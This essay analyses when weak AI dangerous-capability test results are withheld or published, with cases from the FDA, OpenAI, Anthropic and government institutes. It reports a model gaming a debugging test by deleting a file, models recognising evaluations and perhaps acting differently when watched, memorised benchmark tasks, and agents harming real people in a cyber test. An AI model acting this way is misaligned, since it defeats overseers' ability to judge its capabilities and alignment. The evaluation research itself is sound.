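# When to withhold or restrict the results of AI dangerous-capability tests with low validity

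## What makes a test result uninformative, and the ways to restrict it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or producing a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and several governments have set up institutes that also run them. The tests vary greatly in quality. A poor one may flag a harmless model about as readily as a dangerous one, in which case its result should hardly change anyone's beliefs about the risk.

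People who agree that a test result is weak still disagree about what to do with it. Some would withhold it until someone has shown that the test works. Others would publish it with its limits stated, or publish it under a rule that certain decisions may not be based on it. To compare these options, we need a way to describe how weak a result is and a precise account of what restricting it would involve.

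### Who runs the tests, and what rests on them

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's practice, which is fairly typical of the large developers. Staff first work out how an attacker could cause severe harm with a model. They then build a set of tasks that require the abilities the attacker would need, and test whether the model scores highly on them. They define a threshold of ability at which misuse could occur and tie it to a measurable score. The usual purpose is to show that a model is safe. A low score supports the argument that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, and that safeguards are therefore unnecessary. Safety engineers call this kind of structured, evidence-based argument a safety case.

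OpenAI also ties safeguards to levels of capability. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and recommends a course of action, such as approving deployment or doing further testing, and the company's leaders make the final decision. A test result can trigger this process without proving that a model has a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. At that level, its framework requires safeguards during development as well as after release.

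Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It is unclear how much government policy depends on the tests. In 2026, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have run its own tests days beforehand, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these tests had little influence on the outcome.

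When decisions do follow the tests, errors in either direction can do harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the security firm Pattern Labs, describes both kinds. A test that misses a critical ability may lead to the release of a dangerous model. An overly strict test puts needless constraints on a harmless model, and its false alarms may lead people to ignore it when the danger is real.

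### Proxy tasks and elicitation

Testers cannot safely let amateurs try to make a pathogen to see whether a model helps them, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks used in place of the harmful one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that proxies are unavoidable in tests of harmful assistance, but that performance on a proxy does not always predict what people achieve in real conditions. It proposes that a proxy should first predict performance on similar tasks, for instance with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before anyone extends the finding to the harmful task. This is a modest threshold, since a proxy that just meets it explains a quarter of the variation in the results it is supposed to predict.

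*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports two biology experiments that show how much results on a proxy task can differ from results on the task it stands in for. In the first, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The second tested mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. A trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, so this result does not show that the models were useless, but anyone using the written protocols to predict laboratory performance would have expected a larger effect.

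A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the task is a step that every route to the harm requires, since an attacker could otherwise avoid it. If the model succeeds, the result is alarming only when the proxy includes most of what is hard about the real task.

Safety precautions widen the gap further. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and that in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. That decision is easy to defend, but the tighter access makes the test less like a real attack.

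The other main source of doubt is elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because the instructions were clumsy, the time limit was short, the right software tools were missing or its safety training made it refuse. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may try much harder than the developer did. OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of eliciting too weakly and so underestimating their models.

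*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds that many safety cases assume a model that does not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. It also identifies a second assumption, that testers will see lesser abilities as warning signs before dangerous ones appear. Either assumption can fail if the test uses a bad proxy or testers put too little effort into eliciting the ability.

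### Error rates, base rates and the likelihood ratio

Suppose, for simplicity, that every model is either dangerous or harmless and that a test either flags it or passes it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that the test flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous models that it passes. A decision-maker needs to know how probable it is that a particular model is dangerous, given its result. That probability depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the probability of danger before anyone knew the result.

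The likelihood ratio connects them. It states how much more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. For a positive result, one divides the share of dangerous models flagged by the share of harmless models flagged. For a negative result, one divides the share of dangerous models passed by the share of harmless models passed. Bayes' rule, the basic theorem on how evidence should change a probability, then takes a simple form:

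odds of danger after the result = odds of danger before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative because it doesn't change the odds.

In this example, 10% of models are dangerous, and there are two tests for identifying them. The weak test flags 60% of dangerous models and clears 50% of harmless ones. The better test correctly classifies 90% of each group.

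| | Weak test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Harmless models cleared | 50% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 1.2 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Probability of danger after a positive result | 11.8% | 50% |
| Probability of danger after a negative result | 8.2% | 1.2% |

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the weak test flags 60 of them and 450 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 12% of the models it flags are dangerous. It passes 490 models, of which 40, or about 8%, are dangerous. Either result leaves the probability of danger close to the initial 10%. The better test flags 90 dangerous and 90 harmless models. Half of its alarms are still false because harmless models are so much more common, but a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 1.2%.

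This is hard to see from the weak test's headline figure. "Detects 60% of dangerous models" is worthless without the rate of false alarms, even though it sounds useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence. The paper measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure to elicit harm provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five independent failures together provide 2.92 bits.

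Repeating a weak test can make its results informative, but only if the errors are independent, which is hard to achieve. About twelve positives in a row from the weak test in the table would then provide as much evidence as one positive from the better test. If the test goes wrong for the same reason each time, the twelfth positive adds almost nothing to the first. Kaur warns in particular that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

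A test's positive results can also be much more informative than its negative ones, or the reverse. For example, if 10% of models are dangerous and a test flags 30% of those but only 1% of harmless models, a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 77%, while a negative result lowers it only to 7%. Such a test is good for concluding that a danger is present (rule-in use) but nearly useless for concluding that it is absent (rule-out use). Capability tests tend to follow this pattern when the task is close to the real harm, because a model that completes the task has shown that it can, whereas a failure may reflect poor elicitation.

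Other fields also use likelihood ratios to weigh evidence for high-stakes decisions. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) quotes a forensic guideline that requires experts to base their conclusions on a likelihood ratio and indicate at least its order of magnitude. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), on how to argue that a system is safe, supports starting from likelihoods on the practical ground that it is often easier to estimate how probable an observation would be if a claim were true than how probable the claim is given the observation. How far the odds must move before a decision should change depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

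### Three different defects

People call a result "unreliable" for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ.

In the simplest case, the error rates are high and known. The weak test above is invented, but real tests can be this weak when their samples are small. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times from one that does so once in two thousand. If no harmful answer appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower a reader's probability that the model has the higher rate from 10% to just under 8%. The tester can calculate this before running the test, and can also calculate how many more prompts are needed. With the same two rates, a clean result on about 4,600 prompts would cut the odds tenfold, again assuming independent trials.

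More often, nobody knows the error rates. A medical researcher can try a new test on patients whose disease has been confirmed by other methods, but AI testers seldom have a set of models that everyone agrees are dangerous or harmless. The nearest substitute is a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Testers can measure how often the test detects the ability in that model. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the detection rate. The false-positive rate is even harder to estimate. A high detection rate on the control also doesn't guarantee that the test will work on other models, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the reference.

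When a test's false-positive rate is uncertain, so is the meaning of a positive result. Suppose that a test flags 60% of dangerous models and that its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, a positive result raises that to 57% at the lowest false-positive rate and leaves it unchanged at the highest. A reader who thinks these two extremes equally likely should use their average, 32.5%, which gives a 17% probability of danger. A specialist with good reason to believe the lowest rate could justifiably put the probability at 57%, so the same published result can be much more informative to some readers than to others.

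Sources disagree on whether to attach a number at all in such a case. Under the forensic guideline, no proper assessment of a finding is possible if an expert cannot assign a likelihood ratio, for example for lack of knowledge. External reviewers were less strict about a DeepMind safety case, which argued from behavioural tests that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. Two of them tried weighing the evidence formally and found it a useful discipline. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) nevertheless gives no point estimates in its main text, because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The reviewers instead sorted the evidence into verbal grades from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Their main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right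 ability and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

Those disagreements point to the remaining defect, which is that a test can precisely measure the wrong thing. Several groups have tested AI models on puzzles from CSAW, a capture-the-flag hacking competition, but Gekker and colleagues consider some of its challenges only loosely connected to cybersecurity. One is to find a way through a maze. A model could solve such puzzles every time, with negligible measurement error, and its score would still be weak evidence of hacking ability. They also describe a debugging test that scored a model on reproducing the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, returned nothing and got a nearly perfect score.

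In biology, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judges it much less informative about real danger than VCT, a virology test, because WMDP's questions are closer to a textbook, while VCT asks about the tacit know-how that laboratory work on pathogens requires. A high WMDP score may therefore be strong evidence that a model knows textbook facts but weak evidence that it can help anyone build a weapon, so the score's likelihood ratio is very different for the two claims. *FUSE* (2026) extends the argument to other common measures. A model's hazardous knowledge overstates the risk, since the model may refuse to share it. Its refusal rate can understate the risk, since a few answers may be enough to cause harm. The harmfulness of its answers is not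 an adequate measure of risk either, because it can be measured only on the questions the model answered.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and external validity is whether the result carries over to conditions outside the test. More trials will reduce random error, and testing a control model can provide a missing error rate, but neither fixes a test that measures the wrong ability. Adding questions to such a test narrows the margin of error, which can make the result more persuasive without making it more informative about the danger.

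### Forms of restriction, from mildest to strongest

A restriction may cover a score, the method behind it or the test questions. Evaluators often keep the questions private whatever the score, because a model trained on them can pass the test from memory.

The mildest restriction is to publish the score but require a statement of its limits. Kaur offers a template for results in which no harm appeared, covering the exact number of trials and of harmful outputs, the elicitation method, the detection rate on a positive control and the resulting likelihood ratio. A company reporting no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, for example, would also state that the true rate could be as high as one in 174, at 95% confidence. The statement can include odds only if the test's error rates are known; otherwise it can only note that they are unknown. If the test measures the wrong ability, a margin of error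 beside the score would itself mislead, so the statement has to explain in words what the test leaves out.

The next restriction lets anyone read the result but prohibits using it to support specified decisions or claims. For example, a rule could let a company publish its model's low score on a biology quiz but forbid it to cite that score as the reason for leaving out safeguards, which is the argument such tests are typically used to support. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a result for a given use, so the same score might still be acceptable for comparing this year's model with last year's.

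A stronger measure is to release the result only to qualified readers, such as government testers, outside auditors or safety staff at other companies. These specialists may know enough about the test's error rates to learn something from a result that would only confuse others. However, somebody has to decide who is qualified, and that person may have a stake in who is chosen.

Withholding goes further, because people who would otherwise receive the result get nothing. It can last until a validation study is complete or have no end date, and the two differ in practice despite the shared name. The tester still has the withheld result and can keep relying on it in private.

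When a test is retired, nobody, including the tester, gets new results from it. This suits a test that measures the wrong ability, or one that is saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. But retiring a test ends the series of scores that people use to compare new models with old ones, and it can leave a gap before a replacement is ready. Gekker and colleagues advise test designers to estimate at the outset how long a suite will be useful, and suggest setting a deadline for having its successor ready.

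These restrictions are ordered by how much information they withhold, which only loosely matches their practical effect. An unenforced ban on some uses of a result may have less effect than a blunt warning at the top of the report.

### Other reasons for keeping results quiet

Low validity is an unusual reason for secrecy. A more familiar one is the information hazard, a risk that arises when true information becomes known. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* says that publishing tests lets outsiders check and improve them, among other benefits, but that the tests may contain dangerous information, especially those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another reason is to protect commercial secrets. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditors to do their work, without publishing instructions for misuse or exposing their intellectual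 property to theft.

As a test becomes more accurate, its results become more hazardous to publish, the case for withholding them because of low validity weakens, and the commercial reasons for secrecy hardly change. A report that a model reliably helps with a difficult step in making a weapon is useful to an attacker only if it is true. Anyone who calls a score both too unreliable and too dangerous to publish therefore owes an explanation. One possible explanation is that the questions are hazardous and the score is meaningless, but then it would be enough to keep the questions secret and publish the score with a warning.

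An institution's stated reason for restricting a result may also differ from its actual reason. Outsiders cannot easily check a claim about a result they are not allowed to see, and whoever decides whether to restrict it often has a stake in the decision. A developer loses money if an alarming result delays a release, and an official may gain influence by controlling who sees the results.

Events at CAISI in 2026 show how hard it is to tell why test results are being withheld. In June, amid growing concern about national security, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over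 how models are evaluated. The center kept testing and working with other agencies, so parts of the government still had findings that the public could no longer see. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was still not publishing, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics feared that the executive branch could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the White House might bring the center prominence and money. That month Cairncross's office also declined to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

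Much of this rests on anonymous sources, and security and rivalry may both have played a part. Either motive would apply equally to excellent and poor tests. An institution that really objects to a test's validity ought to withhold reassuring results as readily as alarming ones and stop using the result in its own decisions. It ought also to be able to name the evidence that would change its mind, such as a measured detection rate on a control model. A company that cited a test when an earlier model passed, but dismisses it when a later model fails, is acting on some reason other than validity.

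## The case for withholding results until the test is shown to work

People who favour withholding think that whoever offers a test should first show that it works, and that nobody should have to act on its results until then. They argue that a result has practical value only if it could lead someone to a better decision, and one that barely changes the estimated odds of a dangerous capability seldom can.

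### How a weak result can be worse than none

The weak test in the earlier example moves a 10% probability of danger only to 11.8% or 8.2%. Suppose a developer can add safeguards that cost 1 unit and fully prevent the harm, and that a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 5 units of harm. Safeguards are then worth their cost only if the probability of danger exceeds 20%. Both results leave the probability below 20%, so a developer who reasons correctly leaves the safeguards off either way. If the harm were 20 units, the break-even probability would be 5%, and the developer would add them either way. The test can change a sound decision only if the harm is between about 8.5 and 12 times the cost of the safeguards. When the harm is 10 times the cost, following the test cuts the developer's average losses by just 9%.

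Such a result causes problems when people act on it anyway. The table compares the average loss per model, in the same units, under three policies: ignoring the tests and making the best choice from the base rate alone, adding safeguards only after a positive result on the weak test, and adding them only after a positive result on the better test from the same example.

| | Harm of 5 units | Harm of 20 units |
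|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tests | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Follow the weak test | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Follow the better test | 0.23 | 0.38 |

In both columns the developer does better with no test than with the weak one. When the harm is 5 units, the problem is false alarms, because the developer adds safeguards to 51% of models and most of those are harmless. When the harm is 20 units, the problem is false reassurance, because the developer would have protected every model without the test, but now 4% of models are dangerous and released without safeguards. Medicine has both problems. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Clinical Lab Tests Need Stronger FDA Oversight to Improve Patient Safety* lists the harms of inaccurate tests as including needless biopsies and the spread of infections that a test missed.

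This argument assumes that readers trust weak results too much. If every reader discounted them correctly, publishing them would do no harm, so withholding them would achieve nothing. Whether readers do this is an empirical question, but there is reason to doubt it, because they would need the test's error rates, which AI developers rarely publish. Without those rates, a reader who sees that a model "passed" has to guess how much to trust the result.

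A published score can also displace better tests. A company that can cite a score in its safety case has less reason to pay for a laboratory trial that takes months and might give a less favorable result. Outsiders who want to compare models will use whatever score every company reports. OpenAI accepts part of this point in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases and affect research priorities.

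If a weak result can do this much harm, someone has to check whether a given result is weak. The tester is usually best placed to do this, because it chose the tasks, has access to the model and can build a control model to measure the detection rate. Outsiders who can't run the test can't measure its error rates. Withholding the results until this check is done gives the tester a reason to do it.

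### 23andMe and the burden of proof

American regulators applied this reasoning to genetic tests in 2013. 23andMe sold a $99 kit that let customers send in a saliva sample and receive reports on their genetic risks, covering 254 diseases and conditions. On 22 November, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ordered the company to stop marketing the kit until the agency authorised it.

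The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) described the harm that false positives and false negatives could do. Some BRCA mutations raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, so a false positive could lead a woman to have preventive surgery she did not need, and a false negative could leave her unaware of a real risk. FDA officials also worried about the drug-response reports. A customer with a wrong result for warfarin, a blood thinner, might change the dose without a doctor's help and suffer a clot or a bleed.

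The FDA complained that it had no assurance that 23andMe had validated its service analytically or clinically. It did not claim that the results were wrong. Analytical validation shows that a test reads the gene correctly, and clinical validation shows that the result is a sound guide to the patient's health. AI tests need both kinds of evidence too.

The FDA says it had been trying to get this evidence since 2009, through more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails. In January 2013, more than five years after sales began, 23andMe still hadn't finished some of the necessary studies and hadn't started others. The agency heard nothing from the company after May, while 23andMe launched new advertising, including television commercials. This is only the FDA's side of the dispute, but it is still good evidence that a company may put off validation for years when it can sell an unvalidated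 test.

23andMe (2013) announced on 5 December that it would stop giving new customers access to its health-related tests. It continued to provide ancestry reports and raw genetic data without interpretation. Customers from before 22 November kept their health results, according to The Scientist's *23andMe Steps Back* (2013). The company therefore withheld only its interpretation of the data, and only from later customers.

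The FDA allowed the health reports back gradually. In February 2015, it authorised a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that stunts growth and raises the risk of cancer. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test* reports that 23andMe had carried out two accuracy studies and recruited 302 people, chosen to represent the American public, to show that buyers could follow the instructions and understand the results. It was the first direct-to-consumer genetic test the agency had cleared, and in *FDA, 23andMe Open Up Market Pathway For DTC Genetics* (2015), Informa Pharma Intelligence expected it to ease the way for similar ones. At least ten reports on disease risk, including ones for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, followed about three and a half years after the halt.

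The two uses that had most worried the FDA eventually returned in limited form. In March 2018, it authorised a BRCA report that covers three of more than 1,000 known mutations (Diagnostics World, *FDA Authorizes 23andMe BRCA Test For Consumer Use*, 2018). The FDA also authorised reports on how customers metabolise some medicines, after 23andMe supplied data on the reports' accuracy and how well consumers understood them. Those reports must carry a warning not to stop or change any medication because of the results.

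The FDA's standard of proof was thus fairly modest, since it authorised the tests once the company had shown that they detected what it claimed and that buyers understood the reports. The tests still had limits. A negative result on the BRCA report does not rule out mutations it does not test for, and a positive result for a very rare mutation may well be wrong even if the test is accurate. If one person in 1,000 carries a mutation, and a test finds every carrier but wrongly flags one non-carrier in 1,000, about half of its positive results are false. An AI regulator that copied this approach could release results from a test that could show a danger was present but not that it was absent, as long as nobody presented a negative result as proof of safety.

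Critics objected at the time that the FDA had no evidence of harm. Nita Farahany, a professor at Duke University, argued in Live Science's *FDA Limit on 23andMe Genetic Tests Called Unwarranted* that regulators should wait for such evidence before acting. She and the geneticist Robert Green pointed to surveys in which genetic results had not led to distress or inappropriate treatment, but accepted that the question needed more research.

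Skopek (2014) replied in *Patient Empowerment and 23andMe* that their objection would reverse the burden of proof. American law requires a manufacturer to prove that a medical device is safe and effective, but Farahany's approach seemed to require the FDA to assess each device's risks before regulating it. He doubted that even firm evidence of no harm would be enough reason to object to the decision.

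Skopek's reply explains what the law required but doesn't show that the law is wise. A better reason to put the burden on the seller is that the harm can be slow to appear and hard to trace. A woman who wrongly believes she has no BRCA mutation may develop cancer ten years later, long after any customer survey has ended. With AI, an attack might be the first clear evidence that a biology test gave false reassurance.

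Annas and Elias (2014), in *23andMe and the FDA*, defended the agency on different grounds. They argued that genetic information can be misleading or wrong before it has been validated, and that a family history is usually at least as informative about health risks as 23andMe's type of test. They therefore held that the halt deprived nobody of useful information.

This goes too far, because an unvalidated test may still be accurate. If the 2013 service already read the three BRCA mutations correctly, some carriers who would have bought it went without a warning for more than four years. People who favour withholding have to accept some such losses. They can argue that these are smaller than the harm from wrong results, but the FDA had no good estimate of either.

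23andMe could check its test on samples from people known to carry the Bloom mutation. AI testers face a harder task because they rarely have confirmed cases of dangerous models, so a demand for equally strong proof could keep results hidden indefinitely. A fairer rule would state in advance what evidence is enough, such as a measured detection rate on a control model and a false-alarm rate on models clearly too weak to be dangerous.

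### OpenAI's text classifier

The case for withholding results is harder to make when a test is weak but still gives some information. In January 2023, OpenAI released a free tool for judging whether an AI system had written a piece of text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as likely AI-written. OpenAI warned users not to treat it as a primary decision-making tool and described it as very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. On 20 July 2023, OpenAI withdrew the tool, citing only its "low rate of accuracy".

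These figures give a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 (26 divided by 9). If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would flag 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human ones. A flag would therefore raise the probability that AI wrote an essay from 10% to 24%, which is informative, but three-quarters of the flagged students would be innocent. A teacher who wanted to be 95% sure before accusing anyone would have to be about 87% sure before running the tool. An essay that passed would still have about an 8% chance of being AI-written.

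The error rates were uncertain. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* reported another measure of accuracy, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. The classifier scored 0.97 on its validation set but only 0.66 on the challenge set, and nobody knew which set more closely resembled student essays.

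The classifier's results did contain information, so a lack of information can't have justified withdrawing it. With a likelihood ratio of 2.9, it would have been useful where errors do little harm and a person checks every flag. For example, an investigator deciding which of 10,000 suspicious articles to read first would do better with such a tool than by picking at random, and each false flag would waste only a few minutes.

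The best justification for withdrawing OpenAI's detector is that many of its users were likely to be teachers. Universities had embraced such detectors, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023), and the software firm Turnitin said that its detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. A false accusation can seriously harm a student, who has few ways to prove that no machine wrote an essay. OpenAI's warning had been on the page since the launch, but the company could not see or control what teachers did with a flag. If it expected many of them to ignore the warning, withdrawal was reasonable even though the tool was better than chance.

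This defence depends on a prediction about users, and OpenAI published no evidence for that prediction. The defence is also weaker if teachers switched to another company's detector. OpenAI stopped the classifier from producing new results but left its error rates and list of limitations online, so anyone could still learn how poor the old results had been.

Dangerous-capability tests have a different mix of users. A score in a company's safety report goes to a few specialists who can ask about the error rates, and to a much larger audience that can't. Like the investigator with 10,000 articles, the specialists can use a weak signal to decide what to examine next. A company that removes safeguards based on the same signal is closer to the teacher who accuses a student over one flag.

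### When a validated test stops working

OpenAI's two audits of coding tests in 2026 show that validating a test once is not enough. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and the existing code, then writes a fix that has to pass tests the model can't see. It is a general test of coding, not a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it bore on OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key component of the company's "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models.

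OpenAI had validated this test before releasing it. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that they judged sound. By early 2026, the best models were scoring about 81% and improving slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test.

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests rejected correct solutions because they required the fix to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never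 mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so the leading models may have been close to the highest legitimate score.

Other errors favoured the models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce either the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. A model could therefore fail because the test was bad or succeed because it remembered the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers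 to do the same and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later retracted that recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the true share at about 30%. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

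Other organisations had relied on the newer test in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This somewhat supports the claim about crowding out. Developers and commentators wanted a common number, and when one flawed test failed they moved to another that drew its tasks from software projects in much the same way.

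The audits also reveal a difficulty with requiring validation first, because a test's faults can be hard to find until models improve. Three reviewers per problem seemed thorough in 2024, and the test gave a useful signal for a time. As models improved, the faulty problems made up a growing share of those still unsolved, so the faults mattered more. OpenAI found many of them by studying where a strong model failed, which it could not have done before such a model existed. Testers can do this work in private, so the difficulty does not justify publishing early. But permission to publish should expire, perhaps whenever a new generation of models comes out.

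OpenAI retired these tests but left the old scores public, and readers now have a detailed account of why to distrust them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better. That suspicion is easier to assess because OpenAI published examples of the faulty problems, which other programmers can inspect themselves.

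### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

A tester can also decline to give a verdict. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, early access to Claude Opus 4.6 to test the model's alignment, meaning whether it tends to act as its developers intend. A capability test would instead have measured what the model could do.

Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, according to a summary Apollo co-wrote for the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on the model. However, the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment. The summary states that the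 testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

If a misaligned model can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass about as often as an aligned model. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then close to 1, so a pass is little evidence that the model is aligned. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would probably recognise those too.

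Apollo told readers what it had seen and held back only the formal assessment, which Anthropic or anyone else could have cited as a clean result. Britain's AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days. It reported no attempts to sabotage safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. When asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model was right 80% of the time. AISI gave readers more detail than Apollo did, but also a favourable finding that is easy to quote without the warning.

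Apollo's argument is much weaker when the results are bad. If a model sabotaged its developers' work during a test, that would be important whether or not it suspected a test. A tester that decides what to report only after seeing the results can exploit this difference, and the risk of such selective withholding is a serious objection to the whole approach. The tester can reduce this risk by stating before the test which results it would consider informative.

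Apollo's decision did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model in February. Anthropic relied on its other evidence and applied the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. The FDA's order had a stronger effect because the law barred 23andMe from selling the health reports without evidence. No comparable rule applied to Apollo, so the lack of a verdict had no automatic consequence.

Anyone who wants to withhold weak capability results must therefore decide what a developer should do in the meantime. One option is to keep safeguards on until a validated test shows that they are unnecessary. A false pass could then no longer justify removing them, and withholding a true alarm would do less damage because the safeguards would already be in place. However, developers would also keep safeguards on many harmless models. With the numbers used earlier, this is worthwhile when the harm is 20 times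 the cost of the safeguards, but not when it is 5 times.

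## The case for publishing weak results with their limits stated

Even if developers kept safeguards on until a validated test cleared the model, somebody would still have to decide which tests are valid. If testers withhold results, everyone else has to accept that decision without seeing the evidence. People who favour publication think this is worse than circulating weak results. They would release the score, the method and the known limits together, and treat the choice of safeguards as a separate question.

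Supporters of publication also argue that withholding a weak result does not prevent the losses a developer suffers by following it, because the developer can still act on a result the public never sees. A published report could state that the result barely changes the odds that the model has the dangerous capability, and outsiders could then object if the company removed safeguards because of it.

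### Flaws that outsiders can find

Testers are badly placed to notice some of the flaws in their own test, even though they usually know it better than anyone. They chose the tasks because they thought them relevant, and after months of work they may not want to hear that they were wrong. An outside virologist may see at once that a question has two defensible answers, and a statistician may see that the sample is too small, but only if they can read the questions and the method. Gekker and colleagues could object to the maze puzzle in the CSAW hacking competition because they could look at it.

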